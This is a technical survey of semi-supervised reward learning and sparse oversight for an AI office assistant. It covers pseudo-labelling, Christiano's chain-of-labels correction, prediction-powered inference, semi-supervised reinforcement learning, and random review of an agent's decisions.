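*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) applied pseudo-labelling to comparisons between clips of robot behaviour. Unlabelled comparisons are especially easy to get because any two clips in the log make a pair, so a thousand clips give 499,500 pairs. SURF keeps a pseudo-label only if the predictor is more than 99% or 99.9% confident, depending on the task. It also trims each clip at random, assuming that the verdict stays the same if a clip starts or ends slightly earlier.

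On a window-opening task with 400 comparisons, SURF matched an agent trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, the method Park and colleagues built on, did far worse with the same number and had needed 2,500 in an earlier study. On a walking task with 100 comparisons, pseudo-labelling and trimming each helped alone and helped more together. SURF's advantage was greatest with 50 or 100 comparisons.

A lower confidence threshold of 95% worked less well. Park and colleagues suggest that two-way choices need a stricter threshold than tasks with many possible labels, since confidence in the likelier of two options starts at 50%. Their labels came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so confident predictions were probably more reliable than they would be with human labels.

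Researchers have since adapted the method to reward models for language models. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) repeats the basic cycle of guessing, filtering and retraining. It reports results close to those of models trained on the same amount of fully labelled data. More recent work mostly tries to make the guesses more reliable:

- *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) uses a few labelled comparisons to find a score that separates preferred answers from rejected ones. Single answers then get a pseudo-label according to which side of it they fall on. Training starts with the labelled pairs and gradually shifts towards the single answers. This would suit an office log, which seldom contains two alternatives for the same situation.
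- *ConsistRM* (2026) keeps a record of the pseudo-labels that each example has received in earlier rounds and combines them with the current guesses. A single odd prediction then has less influence, but a mistake that the model makes in every round looks perfectly consistent.
- *PerSPL* (2026) trains a reward model for individual users. The first round uses only real comparisons, and later rounds add pseudo-labels. It adjusts its confidence estimates using real comparisons alone, replaces all the pseudo-labels after each round and restarts the reward model from random values.

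PerSPL's precautions would help with the unread contracts. The designers would discard the 2,000 false approvals after each round, so the manager's five rejections could change the next set of guesses. But the old pseudo-labels still help train the model that produces the new ones, and a few labels per user provide little evidence of how accurate highly confident predictions are. If 20 confident predictions all turn out right, the true error rate could still be about 14%.

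### Can unlabelled actions teach anything about approval?

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives a reason to doubt that unlabelled inputs will help. The paper assumes that the process that turns a cause into its effect is independent of how often each cause occurs. Under this assumption, if an input $X$ causes a label $Y$, learning more about the distribution $P(X)$ gives no information about $P(Y \mid X)$, which the predictor needs.

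Approval seems to fit this case, since the manager reads an action and then judges it. For example, knowing that 70% of the assistant's logged emails are long gives no evidence about whether she likes long emails.

In handwritten digit recognition, by contrast, the label causes the input, because a writer decides to write a 7 and then produces the image. Images of the same digit therefore tend to form clusters, which unlabelled images can reveal. Methods such as pseudo-labelling rely on this kind of link between inputs and labels.

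Schölkopf and colleagues tested the idea on published results. For a regression method, they found seven data sets in which the target caused at least some of the inputs and nine in which the inputs caused the target. Unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven of the first group (p = 0.0156, the lowest value their test can give for seven data sets). It usually helped little in the other nine (p = 0.6523). Results for self-training on 26 classification data sets followed the same pattern, although the inputs clearly caused the target in only three of them.

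The evidence is suggestive but limited, because the researchers had to judge the causal direction themselves and a high p-value from nine data sets doesn't rule out a modest benefit. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports that later work found similar results in language processing.

SURF seems to be a counterexample, since its labels were effects of the clips and pseudo-labelling still helped. This may be because a model trained on few examples can't fit every kind of input equally well. Unlabelled clips show which kinds are common, so training can concentrate on them. Schölkopf and colleagues make the related point that a model may need to adapt if the mix of inputs changes, even if the true relationship between inputs and labels stays the same.

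Their independence assumption can also fail in an office. Staff who know the manager's preferences will avoid sending unread contracts, so the rarity of such emails in the staff's records is evidence that she dislikes them. Her preferences influence both the actions and the ratings, and Schölkopf and colleagues expect unlabelled data can help when inputs and labels have a common cause.

Outcome records pair each action with what followed, so a learner can use them to learn how actions lead to results, as discussed in the earlier split between predicting outcomes and rating them. It can't learn this from the input distribution $P(X)$ alone. Some outcomes are also effects of the verdict. If the manager dislikes an email, she may recall it, so predicting her verdict from the recall means inferring a cause from its effect.

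Suppose she disapproves of 10% of emails. She recalls 40% of those and 1% of the others (all invented). A recall raises the chance that she disapproved from 10% to

$$\frac{0.10\times0.40}{0.10\times0.40+0.90\times0.01}\approx 82\%$$

The absence of a recall lowers the probability that she dislikes an email only to about 6%, because she never recalls most of the emails she dislikes. The assistant also can't use a recall when deciding whether to send the email, since it hasn't happened yet. It needs one predictor that uses hindsight to estimate her approval of past actions, and another trained to predict those estimates before the outcome is known.

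### Christiano's chain of labels

In *Semi-supervised learning from side information*, Christiano (2016) proposes doing this by arranging the available signals in a chain, each harder to obtain than the last and more informative about the true label. In his example, a proxy reward is the easier signal to obtain and a human evaluation is the true label. For the office assistant, the proxy could be whether a client signs within a week, which software records for every contract, and the true label would be the manager's rating. A longer chain could go from the signature to a quick rating by the manager, and then to a rating she gives after an hour's thought.

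Let $z_0$ be the situation and action, $z_1, z_2, \dots$ the successive signals, and $y$ the true label. The predictor $f_i$ estimates $y$ from all the signals up to $z_i$. The method works backwards through the chain:

1. The best-informed predictor learns from the true labels.
2. Its estimates become training targets for the predictor below it, which sees one signal fewer but has many more examples.
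3. This continues down to $f_0$, which sees only the situation and action. The assistant uses $f_0$ to choose what to do.

On its own, this would be pseudo-labelling with a better-informed teacher, and any systematic error at the top would pass down to $f_0$. Christiano therefore adds a correction wherever the scarcer label is available, which makes the targets right on average. The targets also have low variance when the estimates are good.

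The simplest case has one cheap signal, which is always available, and one true label. Let $f$ be the estimate from the cheap signal. The true label is present at random with probability $\varepsilon$, and $R$ is 1 when it is present and 0 when it isn't. The training target is

$$T = f + \frac{R}{\varepsilon}\,(y-f)$$

The target is $f$ for an action without a true label and $f + (y-f)/\varepsilon$ for an action with one. Dividing the error $y-f$ by $\varepsilon$ lets it represent the errors on similar unlabelled actions too.

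To see that the target is unbiased, hold $f$ and $y$ fixed and average over whether the label is present. Since $\mathbb{E}[R]=\varepsilon$,

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid f,y] = f + \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}(y-f) = y$$

This is true however bad $f$ is. The quality of $f$ affects only the variance. Because $\mathrm{Var}(R)=\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(T \mid f,y) = \frac{(y-f)^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}(y-f)^2$$

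The total variance is the variance of the average target plus the average of this variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = \mathrm{Var}(y) + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f)^2\big]$$

Suppose the manager labels one action in 100 and approves of half, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $\mathrm{Var}(y)$ is 0.25. If $f$ is always 0.5, its average squared error is 0.25 and the variance of the target is $0.25 + 99 \times 0.25 = 25.0$. If outcome data reduces the average squared error to 0.05, the variance falls to $0.25 + 99 \times 0.05 = 5.2$.

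With 100,000 actions and 1,000 labels, the constant guess estimates her overall approval rate with a standard error of $\sqrt{25/100{,}000} \approx 0.016$, the same as averaging the 1,000 labels alone. The better predictor reduces the standard error to 0.007. Without the predictor, she would need to supply about 4,800 labels to match that.

The number of labels saved depends on how much the signal reveals about approval. In the example of recalled emails, where the manager disapproves of 10% of emails, knowing which were recalled reduces the squared error only from 0.090 to 0.064. The variance falls in the same proportion, so 1,000 labels with recall data are as useful as about 1,400 without it.

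### Correcting the unread contracts

The correction also repairs the error that pseudo-labelling entrenched. If the predictor gives 2,000 unread contracts a 97% chance of approval, and the manager happens to label exactly 20 of them and rejects them all, the average target is

$$0.97 + \frac{1}{2{,}000}\times 20 \times \frac{0-0.97}{0.01} = 0$$

The approval predictor $f_0$ can learn this average by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and the targets. The target is about −96 for each labelled contract and 0.97 for each unlabelled one. The number of labels also varies by chance, which gives the average a standard error of about 0.22. Training on such targets can therefore be unstable when labels are rare.

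The derivation depends on several conditions:

- **Random labels.** Whether an action gets a label must not depend on the verdict, once the learner takes the recorded signals into account. If the manager rates only emails that annoy her, the correction will make the assistant too cautious.
- **Known probabilities.** She can label 10% of deletions and 0.1% of filing decisions, as long as the designers divide each correction by the right probability. The probability must never be zero. If nobody ever reviews filing, there is nothing to correct the guesses with.
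- **Separate data.** The predictor $f$ must not have trained on the label that later corrects it. A predictor that has memorised its labels makes no errors on them, so the correction disappears even if the predictor is wrong about everything else.
- **The right label.** The correction removes errors relative to $y$. If $y$ is a hurried rating, the assistant learns to predict hurried ratings.

A longer chain can help with the last condition. Suppose that, out of 100,000 actions, 1,000 chosen at random have quick ratings and 100 of those also have careful ones. The outcome log predicts careful ratings with a squared error of 0.15, and adding the quick rating reduces this to 0.05 (all figures are invented). If $\varepsilon_1 = 0.01$ is the chance of a quick rating and $\varepsilon_2 = 0.1$ is the chance that a careful one follows, applying the correction twice gives a variance of

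$$0.25 + \frac{1-\varepsilon_1}{\varepsilon_1}(0.15) + \frac{1}{\varepsilon_1}\cdot\frac{1-\varepsilon_2}{\varepsilon_2}(0.05) \approx 60$$

The variance is about 150 with the log and the 100 careful ratings but no quick ratings, and 250 with the careful ratings alone. The chain therefore gives 100 careful ratings the same variance as about 416 careful ratings alone, but most of the remaining variance comes from having so few careful ratings.

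### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians use almost the same correction in prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. To estimate an average from $n$ labelled cases and $N$ unlabelled ones, they calculate

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)$$

If a model predicts that the manager would approve of 80% of unlabelled actions, but its predictions on labelled ones are six percentage points too high on average, the estimate is 74%. Dividing by the actual number of labels, instead of using the probability $\varepsilon$, also removes some noise. For the unread contracts, the estimate would be exactly 0 whether she had labelled 15 or 25 of them.

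Prediction-powered inference produces confidence intervals for quantities such as an average or a regression coefficient, while Christiano's method produces a training target for every action, so that a predictor can learn which actions the overseer would approve of. A valid interval for the manager's overall approval rate doesn't show whether she would approve of a particular email.

The correction can increase the variance if the predictor is very bad. For example, a squared error of 0.5 would raise the variance in the one-level example from 25 to about 50. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by choosing how much weight to give the predictions, from none to full weight. It reports that this is essentially never worse than ignoring the predictions or trusting them fully.

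Setting labels aside for the correction also leaves fewer for training. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) use the same small labelled set for both purposes and still correct for the predictor's errors. They found this consistently more powerful than reserving some labels for training, and its confidence intervals varied less.

Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, come closer to Christiano's chain. They divide a budget between true labels and human preferences over AI-generated labels. They treat this as a "monotone missing data" problem, in which each more expensive signal is available only where the cheaper ones are. They prove that their estimator is as precise as possible given enough data, and that it remains reliable if some of the supporting models are poor. Like prediction-powered inference, it estimates properties of the whole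 data set rather than the verdict on each action.

### AI feedback as the cheap signal

An AI model can guess how the overseer would rate any action, including actions whose outcomes will take months to appear. Designers can use these guesses in place of her labels, or as side information and use her labels to correct them. If the guesses replace her labels, the approval predictor will learn every systematic difference between the AI model's judgement and hers.

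The variance formula gives a rough estimate of how useful the guesses are as side information. The table assumes that the manager labels 1% of actions and approves of half, that the AI model is equally accurate on good and bad actions, and that the designers know its accuracy.

| How often the AI model agrees with the manager | Variance of the target | What 1,000 of her labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
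| 50% | 25.0 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 16.1 | 1,550 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 2,730 |
| 95% | 5.0 | 5,050 |
| 99% | 1.2 | 20,300 |

An AI model that agrees with her 80% of the time saves relatively few labels. Most of the benefit comes at high levels of agreement, and measuring that agreement requires her own labels.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied the choice between many cheap labels and a few good ones. For standard question-answering tasks, they used a small language model's labels as the cheap ones, at an assumed cost of $0.10 each, and correct answers as the good ones, at $1 each. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, on the cheap labels and then on the good ones. The table shows the best average accuracy at each budget on three of the tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

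| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only cheap labels worked best when the budget was very small, because there was too little money to buy enough good ones to train on. Cheap labels were a waste with a large budget, and a mixture worked best in between. At $257, the best mixture had about nine cheap labels for every good one, which split the money roughly evenly between the two kinds. Adding two worked examples to each prompt raised accuracy by up to five percentage points at the same cost.

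These budgets leave out the 8,000 correct answers on which Mallen and Belrose first trained the small model so that it could produce the cheap labels. At 240 judgements a day, the manager would need more than a month to provide that many. An AI model could produce cheap labels without them if written instructions described her preferences well enough, but the experiment didn't test this.

Larger models needed fewer good labels. On a broad test of academic knowledge, a few hundred good labels were enough to elicit most of what the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 had learned, but they didn't reliably do the same for the 8-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with about ten good labels. These models had probably learned the relevant facts before seeing any labels, but they wouldn't have already learned one manager's unwritten rules.

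In *WorldPM*, too, a small set of human labels did about as well as a much larger set from GPT-4. Machine labels can still be worth buying if they are cheap enough, but collecting more of them doesn't bring them closer to the overseer's judgement.

Recent studies therefore try to combine human and AI labels. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes a method by Miranda and colleagues (2025) that predicts how well a reward model will perform with different mixtures of the two, and is then used to choose which comparisons people should label. Miranda and colleagues tested it on reward models and on choosing the best of several answers, but left open whether the benefits carry over to training a language model on those labels.

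*Who Should We Listen to More?* trains a language model directly on a mixture of people's labels for selected comparisons and an AI model's probabilities for the rest. Using probabilities preserves some of the AI model's uncertainty, which rounding to a firm verdict would discard. The study also examines whether the resulting model serves people with different preferences, because an AI model that predicts the majority's view could be accurate on average and still wrong about most of one person's choices.

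*DeDPO* (2026) applies a correction for biased labels to the training of image generators. Its artificial labels come either from the generator's own implied preferences or from a separate model that can interpret images and text. The study excludes reward models already trained on large collections of human preferences, because using them would hide the human labelling that the method is meant to reduce. A fair test for the office assistant would likewise have to exclude any AI model that had already learned from thousands of the manager's ratings, because its guesses wouldn't show how to manage with only 200.

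## Reinforcement learning when most episodes carry no approval

*Semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, a May 2016 post by Christiano, describes the problem of training an agent that sees its reward in only some episodes. The other episodes still show the agent where its actions lead, which helps it plan towards later rewards. They help much less when the agent chooses each action for the approval that action would get, without counting approval for later actions.

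### Labelled and unlabelled episodes

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, such as getting a contract signed. The agent sees its reward only in labelled episodes. In the others it sees everything except the reward, but it still has to do well. Christiano describes a random variant, in which every episode has the same chance of being labelled, and an active variant, in which the agent decides when to ask for a label.

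The simplest agent ignores the unlabelled episodes. If 1% of episodes carry labels, it needs about a million episodes to see 10,000 rewards. Christiano suggested several algorithms that would make better use of the rest. Broadly, an agent can:

- fit a reward predictor to the labelled episodes and use its estimates in the others;
- train that predictor with semi-supervised methods, so that unlabelled episodes help to shape it;
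- ask for labels where the predictor is unsure;
- use every episode to improve its estimates of how much reward will follow from each situation;
- train a model of its environment on every episode and use the model to plan.

Christiano proposed comparing algorithms by the score $N + 1000F$, where $N$ is the total number of episodes, $F$ is the number with labels, and lower is better. Each label counts as much as 1,000 episodes. In an invented example, an agent that learns a task from 10,000 fully labelled episodes scores 10,010,000, while one that needs 200,000 episodes but only 500 labels scores 700,000. With the same 500 labels, the second agent could use up to 9.5 million episodes and still score lower than the first.

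The comparison depends on the price of a label. If a label cost only as much as 10 episodes, the first agent would cost the equivalent of 110,000 episodes and the second 205,000. The two agents would cost the same if a label cost as much as 20 episodes.

### Approval of episodes and approval of actions

A transition is a record of an action and the situation that followed it. Office logs contain huge numbers of them. The Bellman equation, which most reinforcement learning methods rely on, shows where they enter the calculation:

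$$Q(s,a) \;=\; r(s,a) \;+\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

The value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is the immediate reward plus the average value of the situations that may follow. The agent can learn the probabilities $P$ of those situations from the transitions it observes, even when nobody has rated anything.

Suppose the manager rates whole contract episodes as good or bad. Clients have questions after 60% of the assistant's short emails and 30% of its long ones. She approves of 40% of the episodes with questions and 90% of those without (all figures are invented). Long emails are better because they lead to an approved episode 75% of the time, compared with 60% for short ones.

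With 50 labelled episodes for each kind of email, the assistant could compare the two approval rates directly, but the standard error of the difference would be about 0.09, so a gap of 0.15 could easily be chance. If the assistant already knows from thousands of unlabelled episodes how often each email leads to questions, it needs labels only to learn how the manager's approval depends on whether there are questions. The same 100 labels then give a standard error of about 0.025. Without the unlabelled episodes, the assistant would need nearly 14 times as many labels to do as well. This works only if the choice of email affects her approval solely through whether it leads to questions.

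Now suppose the manager rates each email by itself, and the assistant sends the one with the highest predicted rating. The second term of the Bellman equation disappears, along with the transition probabilities. The logs still show that short emails lead to questions, but this matters only as evidence of how she would rate an email. The logs help predict her ratings if she knows about the questions and marks short emails down for them, but not if she doesn't care about questions, however many episodes they cover.

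Most experiments on semi-supervised reinforcement learning fall under the first case, because they use agents that add up rewards over many steps. An approval-directed agent in Christiano's sense falls under the second, so the label savings in those experiments don't automatically carry over to it.

### Learning the goal from the agent's own successes

Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, study a version of this problem in which the reward is available in some settings but not in others. A self-driving car, for example, might practise on closed courses where engineers can score it, then drive on public roads where they can't. It can practise on the closed courses without limit, but that isn't enough to prepare it for every road.

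Their method, semi-supervised skill generalization (S3G), resembles inverse reinforcement learning, but the agent supplies its own demonstrations:

1. The agent learns the task in the labelled settings by ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. It records how it behaves there and treats the records as demonstrations.
3. In the unlabelled settings, it looks for a reward function that would make the demonstrations likely, compared with its current behaviour.
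4. It adjusts its behaviour to earn more of that reward, then returns to step 3.

Step 3 assumes that the probability of an episode $\tau$ is proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$, where $R(\tau)$ is its total reward. This applies the earlier formula for single choices to whole episodes.

Finn and colleagues tested S3G on simulated robots. The unlabelled settings had taller obstacles or a heavier arm. The table shows how often each agent succeeded across a wide range of conditions.

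| Task | Labelled settings only | Predicted reward | S3G | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving around an obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Reaching with a two-part arm | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Jumping over a wall | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

The "predicted reward" agent used a reward function fitted directly to the labels. On two of these tasks it did worse than an agent trained only in the labelled settings. On a fourth task, in which the arm had to find its target in a camera image, S3G succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 69% for the agent trained only in the labelled settings.

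S3G did better than training with the true reward on two tasks. Finn and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave the agent better guidance toward the goal. The averages for the tasks in the table come from only three runs each, and an agent that succeeds 36% of the time with the true reward is a weak baseline.

The experiments don't show a large saving in labels either. S3G needed 200 to 600 labelled trials per task, plus 300 to 1,400 unlabelled ones, while the agent with the true reward used 250 to 650 labelled trials. But S3G lets an agent keep learning where labels are impossible to collect. The office assistant might learn in the manager's office and then work in branches she never visits. However, S3G treats the agent's earlier behaviour as a good example, so a bad habit she hadn't noticed could become part of the goal S3G infers.

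### Treating missing rewards as zero

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used the much cruder method of giving every unlabelled step the lowest possible reward, which they set to zero. Their agents used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed log without trying anything new.

The method seems bound to teach the wrong lesson, but the error can cancel out. Let $f(s,a)$ be the share of records of an action that carry labels. Adding zeros for the rest changes the action's average reward from $r(s,a)$ to

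$$f(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

If someone labels a random 1% of the log and unlabeled episodes count as zero, each action's average approval shrinks to a hundredth of its true value, so the best action stays the best. Apart from a constant factor, this is the same as the correction in Christiano's chain of labels with zero as the guess.

The cancellation fails when some actions get more labels than others. Suppose the manager reviews 10% of deletions and approves half of those, and reviews 1% of filing decisions and approves 90% of those. Deletions then get an average reward of 0.05 and filing decisions get 0.009, so the assistant learns to prefer deleting.

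Yu and colleagues combined 10,000 labelled steps with much larger unlabelled logs. The table gives benchmark scores for a one-legged hopping robot and a four-legged robot in a maze. "Reweighted" means the method kept only the unlabelled steps that seemed valuable compared with the labelled ones.

| Task | Labelled behaviour | Unlabelled behaviour | Labelled data only | Zero reward | Zero reward, reweighted | True reward throughout |
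|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | Expert | Varied | 17.2 | 82.7 | 82.6 | 83.1 |
| Large maze | Expert | Varied | 0.7 | 33.1 | 47.1 | 50.2 |
| Hopping | Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Hopping | Expert | Mediocre | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Hopping | Mediocre | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Hopping | Mediocre | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |

In the mazes, assigning zero reward did far better than using a learned reward predictor, which scored 0.0 in both. Yu and colleagues think the predictor had too few labels to generalise. An agent also seeks out steps whose reward the predictor overestimates, whereas a zero can only underestimate the reward. But when a robot arm had to close a door, an agent with a reward predictor succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 12% for one with zero rewards.

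These results need careful interpretation because the score in the last row of the table rose from 28.7 to 106.7 even though every expert step carried a reward of zero. Offline methods keep an agent close to the behaviour in its log, so adding expert behaviour improved the agent regardless of the labels. An office assistant trained this way would move towards whatever the staff usually do. That would help if the manager approves of their habits, but the zero rewards are not evidence that she does.

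Yu and colleagues also prove a bound on how well the method works. Unlabelled data reduces the part of the error that comes from having a limited log, and this part carries the factor

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. The factor is 9,900 when $\gamma$ is 0.99, 90 when it is 0.9 and zero when only the immediate reward matters. The theory therefore promises the most for long tasks. For an agent that looks only at immediate approval, this benefit vanishes.

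*Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the zero with a lower bound on the reward of each unlabelled step, so the agent gets some credit for actions that the labels suggest are good. Its guarantee requires the log to cover enough of the relevant behaviour, which becomes more likely as unlabelled data accumulates. A more cautious version that also allows for uncertainty about transitions needs less coverage but requires a more complex calculation.

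### Rating behaviour that hasn't happened

Transitions can also help an overseer give better labels. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, use them to build a model of the environment, then ask a person to judge behaviour that the model has imagined. They call the method ReQueST, for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization:

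1. The agent explores at random, and a model learns to predict what follows each action.
2. The model generates imagined behaviour, chosen partly because the reward model is unsure about it or rates it very high or very low.
3. The user labels each imagined step as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. The reward model learns from the labels, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until it stops improving.
5. The agent plans its actions with both models.

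In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It trained in the corner near the goal but started the test near the trap. After training with ReQueST, the reward model recognised every unsafe position and the agent never entered the trap. The comparison agents could get labels only for places they had visited. They learned about none of the unsafe positions, and 75% of their attempts failed.

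Reddy and colleagues designed this test so that ordinary exploration would rarely reach the trap, and the result therefore shows what ReQueST can do under favourable conditions. ReQueST also beat the comparison agents in a car-racing game. In the navigation test, it had to show positions to the user that the agent couldn't have reached from its starting point. In the racing game, it did best when it showed only behaviour that was possible under its model. Reddy and colleagues note that unfamiliar scenes can be hard for a user to judge, but their experiments couldn't measure how well people judge them because a program always played the user.

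Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea with human contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The contractors supplied both the safe behaviour used to train the environment model and the feedback used to train the reward model. The agent collected objects in a three-dimensional world and behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning.

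ReQueST is useful even when each action needs its own approval, because the manager can rate unsent emails alongside their predicted replies. But if the predictions are wrong, she will be judging consequences that wouldn't happen.

### Counting episodes and labels separately

Two theoretical results show how differently the two costs can behave. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, ask how many episodes an agent needs if it learns the reward only after it has finished exploring. Let $S$ be the number of possible situations, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the length of an episode and $\epsilon$ the shortfall in reward that the designers will accept. Leaving out logarithms and smaller terms, their algorithm needs at most about

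$$\frac{H^5S^2A}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes. They also prove that every algorithm needs at least some constant multiple of $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$ in the worst case. An agent that knows the reward from the start needs only about $H^2SA/\epsilon^2$. With 1,000 situations, exploring without a reward therefore takes about 1,000 times as many episodes. In return, the agent can use the same data for any number of rewards.

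Later work narrowed both gaps. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reviews algorithms whose data requirements grow more slowly with episode length. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) argues that exploring without rewards requires no extra data in linear environments, where transition probabilities are a linear function of known features of the situation and action.

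None of these bounds includes the number of labels needed. In Jin and colleagues' setting, the agent receives the entire reward function at once after exploring. If an overseer had to specify that function by hand for 1,000 situations and ten actions, she would need to make 10,000 judgements, which would take about 42 days at 240 a day. If her judgement also depended on which of 40 steps the agent had reached, she would need to make 400,000. Jin and colleagues say that learning the reward isn't usually the main obstacle, because an agent that explores thoroughly will see it often enough. That is true when the environment supplies a reward at every visit, but an overseer labels only some visits.

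Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, do count the labels. Their agent also explores without a reward, then asks a person whether selected actions were good or bad. The number of questions is at most about

$$\frac{H\,d^2}{\Delta^2}$$

again leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $d$ measures how complex the person's judgements are, and is at most proportional to the number of features when a linear formula describes them. The margin $\Delta$ is how far above 50% her accuracy always stays, so a person who is right at least 80% of the time has a margin of 0.3.

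This bound doesn't depend on $S$ or $\epsilon$. A more complicated environment requires more exploration but no more questions, as long as the person's judgements don't become more complicated too. The accuracy target $\epsilon$ doesn't affect the number of questions because of the margin. Once the learner has estimated her answers closely enough to tell which side of 50% each one falls on, it can determine the reward exactly and doesn't need to ask more.

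The result rests on some strong assumptions:

- The learner must start with a set of possible models that includes the correct description of her answers.
- Her accuracy must exceed 50% by the margin for every action. If it falls from 80% to 60%, the bound becomes nine times as large.
- Her more frequent answer counts as correct by definition, even if she would change it after an hour's thought.

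The bound is also loose. With 50 features, a margin of 0.3 and a single step, it comes to about 27,800 questions, or 116 days of the overseer's work, before including the constants it omits. The earlier approximation for a reward model with 50 useful features suggested that 500 labels could give good predictions. The bound is a guarantee for difficult cases, so it doesn't predict how many questions a typical case will need.

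Kong and Yang's own simulation needed far fewer. With a margin of 0.05, the agent came within 0.01 of the best possible reward after about 2,000 steps and 150 questions. An agent that chose its questions carefully needed about 70 to come within 0.02, compared with 200 for one that didn't choose.

They also prove the same limit on questions for an agent that learns from an existing log, which is closer to the office assistant's position. If the assistant chooses each action by immediate approval, it has no later rewards to plan for, so exploration matters mainly for finding the situations it needs to ask about. The main concern is then how many labels it needs.

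### Language models with few known answers

Recent work applies the same idea to training language models to reason. Software can automatically reward a correct answer only if someone has supplied the right answer for comparison. *TraPO* (2025) trains on a small set of problems with known answers and a large set without. Majority voting, which rewards the model's most common answer, could reinforce its mistakes on the problems without known answers, so *TraPO* uses the known answers to keep the estimated rewards tied to correct ones. It reports results close to those of full supervision with 10% of the labelled data.

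*DecomposeRL* (2026) trains a model to check claims by breaking them into questions. Only three of its seven rewards depend on knowing whether the claim is true, and the other four work the same way on every claim. When the label is missing, one of the three, the reward for how well the questions cover the claim, uses the verdict reached by most of the model's own attempts instead.

The office assistant could divide its rewards similarly. Software could check in every episode whether an email had the right attachment, and the manager's approval would be needed only for what software can't check. But *TraPO*'s labels are answers to problems with a fixed solution. One manager's judgement is harder to infer from agreement among a model's attempts, because they may all be based on the same wrong idea of what she wants.

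### Can it compete with ordinary reinforcement learning?

Developers are unlikely to adopt approval-based training if agents trained on cheap outcome rewards learn much faster. Suppose one judgement by the overseer costs ten times as much as running the agent for an episode. Labelling every episode multiplies the cost of training by 11. Labelling one in ten only doubles it, and labelling one in 100 adds 10%. Whether sparse labelling saves money overall depends on how much more slowly the agent learns with so few labels.

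Christiano and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and *TraPO* all report agents that learned well when only a small share of their experience was labelled. However, in Yu and colleagues' experiments, the reward predictors failed in the mazes, and unlabelled data sometimes made the hopping robot perform worse.

These tasks had simple goals, so the results may not carry over to learning from an overseer's approval. An agent trained to win a game can learn an accurate model of the score and use it to compare a huge number of possible moves. If the reward comes from an overseer who thinks hard about each judgement, the agent must use a rougher model of her, or spend much more computation on each comparison and so test fewer options. Either way, it could choose worse actions, even with plenty of labels. Most of the experiments don't test for this problem, because a short program could compute the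 hidden reward.

A supporter can reply that even a tenfold slowdown may be acceptable if the alternative is to give up reinforcement learning altogether. That depends on how much reinforcement learning adds. If the overseer can show the agent what to do, supervised learning from her demonstrations might work nearly as well. Reinforcement learning has a clearer advantage when rating an action is easier than demonstrating it, or when the agent needs to do better than its teacher.

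None of these experiments ran a direct test, which would give one agent immediate approval from a real overseer in a small share of episodes, give another a free outcome reward in every episode, and compare the two at the same total cost.

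## Choosing which actions the overseer reviews

An overseer who can review only 240 of an agent's 100,000 daily decisions needs a rule for picking them. A random sample shows how well the agent does on average but usually misses rare, serious mistakes. Active learning can pick more informative decisions, but the reviewed sample then no longer represents the rest.

### Reviewing at random

Christiano's version of random review is called counterfactual oversight. He describes it in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. Whenever the system needs a judgement, it flips a biased coin, which might come up heads 0.001% of the time. If it does, the system consults the overseer. Either way, the system acts on a prediction of what she would say if the coin came up heads. At 100,000 decisions a day, she would review one a day on average. If she can review 240 a day, the probability of heads could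 be raised to 0.24%.

Christiano gives two reasons to keep consulting the overseer. She needs some practice to remember what the job involves, and the predictor needs examples. A sophisticated predictor might need very few, because it could infer from a request to be careful with some boxes that she wouldn't want anyone to drop them. A weak predictor may need regular reviews, but many similar systems could share them.

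Christiano also suggests recording the context of some decisions and testing whether an AI or a person better predicts what the overseer would conclude after long deliberation. He thinks that if the AI predicts better, the case against automating those decisions becomes much weaker.

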